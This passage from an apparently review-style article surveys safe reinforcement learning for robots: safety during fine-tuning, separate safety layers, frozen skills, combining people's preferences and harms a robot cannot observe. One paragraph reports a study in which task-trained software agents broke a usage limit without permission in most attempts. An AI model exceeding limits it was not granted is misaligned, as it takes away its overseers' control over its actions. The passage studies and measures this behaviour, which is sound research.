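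Other experiments measure safety directly. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) trained a simulated robot to use a faucet and then to press a button, with the same definition of safety for both tasks. A standard algorithm for constrained problems broke the safety limits more often just after the switch, and again when the button task returned. Safe EWC, a method designed to retain earlier learning, avoided these increases.

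A physical robot that played air hockey showed a similar problem. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) fine-tuned a general-purpose robot policy on expert demonstrations. Violations of the safety constraints increased with more training, even though the data included safe demonstrations. The policy learned by imitation, so a task reward did not cause the increase. When a separate safety layer corrected the policy's commands, the robot obeyed the constraints throughout and became more successful at the game.

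Keeping safety separate from the main policy is an older idea. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) warned that an agent might forget how to avoid hazards when it is retrained, and added a second "instinct" policy that can change the main policy's actions. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), a safety critic trained during pretraining restricts which actions the agent may try during fine-tuning, and adds a penalty when it predicts danger. The task reward can then change the policy without removing the restriction, but the restriction is only as reliable as the critic's predictions on the new task.

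Designers can also freeze the pretrained skills and train only a new policy that selects among them. The task reward can then change the order of the skills but can't teach the robot a movement that none of them contains, so a robot with no skill for hot pans won't acquire one this way. Kim and colleagues' robot was much safer when it selected from skills learned under constraints, but both sides of that comparison used frozen skills, so it doesn't show how much safety freezing preserves. Two safe skills can also be dangerous in sequence, for example if one extends the arm over a person and the next opens the gripper.

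A policy can stay largely safe even when fine-tuning updates all of it. *FOSP* (2024) used a world model and safety constraints during fine-tuning, and reported almost no violations on new tasks in simulation. After transfer to a harder navigation task, a robot violated the constraints slightly more at first, but the violations then fell quickly. This is a good result, though the robot could still break a fragile object during that early period.

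Researchers have found comparable losses in software agents. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested agents in pairs of situations that differed in whether the agent had permission to exceed a usage limit, with 48 attempts at each. The table shows results from the paper.

| Agent | Broke the limit without permission | Exceeded it when allowed to |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 27.1% | 68.8% |
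| Trained on the task | 75.0% | 100% |
| Given safety training | 8.3% | 93.8% |

Training on the task alone nearly tripled the violations. The agent with safety training mostly respected the limit but still used the extra permission when it was granted. A household robot would need to make the same distinction between touching a hot pan while cooking and touching one while exploring. Safety training also reduced, but did not eliminate, violations in an agent that had already learned them from the task.

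Another approach is to prepare a model for fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains language models so that small later changes lower their safety score only slightly. In tests with two models, they kept more of that score during ordinary fine-tuning. Something similar might work for a pretrained robot. Of these experiments, only the one by Zhao and colleagues began with pretraining on an exploration objective, and it didn't measure safety.

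### Whose preferences, and which harms?

Even a safeguard that survived fine-tuning would need to reflect the right preferences. Suppose ten people share an office, and the robot takes a shortcut through a narrow corridor. Nine get their post slightly sooner and rate the shortcut +1. The tenth, who uses a wheelchair and can't get past the robot, rates it −5. The average is +0.4, so a reward based on average ratings favours the shortcut. Giving everyone a veto would protect the tenth person, but if each person vetoed a different room, the robot would have little left to explore. More ratings would give a better estimate of what people want, but wouldn't settle how to combine their ratings.

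Some harms are also missing from what the robot observes. Suppose a robot explores a flat at night, and in one building out of five the noise wakes somebody next door. If the robot can't detect the neighbour, all five flats look the same to it. The best possible cost estimate for an observation o is the average

ĉ(o) = E[c | o]

which is 0.2 if waking someone costs 1. The robot will then be too cautious in four flats and not cautious enough in the fifth. Training on more flats won't fix this. The robot needs another sensor, or someone has to tell it about the neighbour.

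One way to avoid writing down every preference is to learn unstated rules from people who already follow them. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compared several methods that do this. On a simulated navigation task, an agent with no constraint had an average cost of 49.15. Two methods that inferred a constraint from the demonstrations did worse, at 62.60 and 62.97, while the paper's own method, SafeQIL, reduced the cost to 34.22. On another task, SafeQIL reduced the cost from 392.20 to 29.28, but a rival method reduced it to 5.49.

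Demonstrations can help a great deal, but a rule wrongly inferred from them may be worse than no rule. Demonstrations also don't show why an expert avoided something. A person who never touches the stove while dusting might consider it dangerous or might simply have no reason to touch it. A robot has to guess which, and the answer matters when someone asks it to cook.

### How researchers describe the risk

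Zhao and colleagues write in an appendix that an exploring agent may be unaware of dangers and could harm itself or nearby agents. They suggest that constraints could help but do not test any. They also note that a method that keeps retrieving old records could breach privacy rules, and they recommend cleaning the data before real-world use.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* that they "do not foresee any ethical concerns" with their work. Their method extends METRA by training a second policy to propose skills that the agent is still getting better at. Their assessment is reasonable for the experiments, which were simulated and mainly involved a point and a four-legged robot moving through mazes. But they also mention real-world manipulation as an application, where the robot would concentrate on movements it had not yet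 mastered. The method keeps proposed skills close to states the robot has already reached, which might reduce surprises, though Zhang and colleagues included this to make learning easier.

Bagatella and colleagues are neutral, saying only that the potential impact of their work falls within that of machine learning and robotics in general. These examples are too few to show a trend, and a short impact statement is weak evidence of how carefully researchers have thought about safety. Zhao and colleagues give a warning and Zhang and colleagues offer reassurance, but both groups measured how well their agents learned and explored without recording what harm the agents did.
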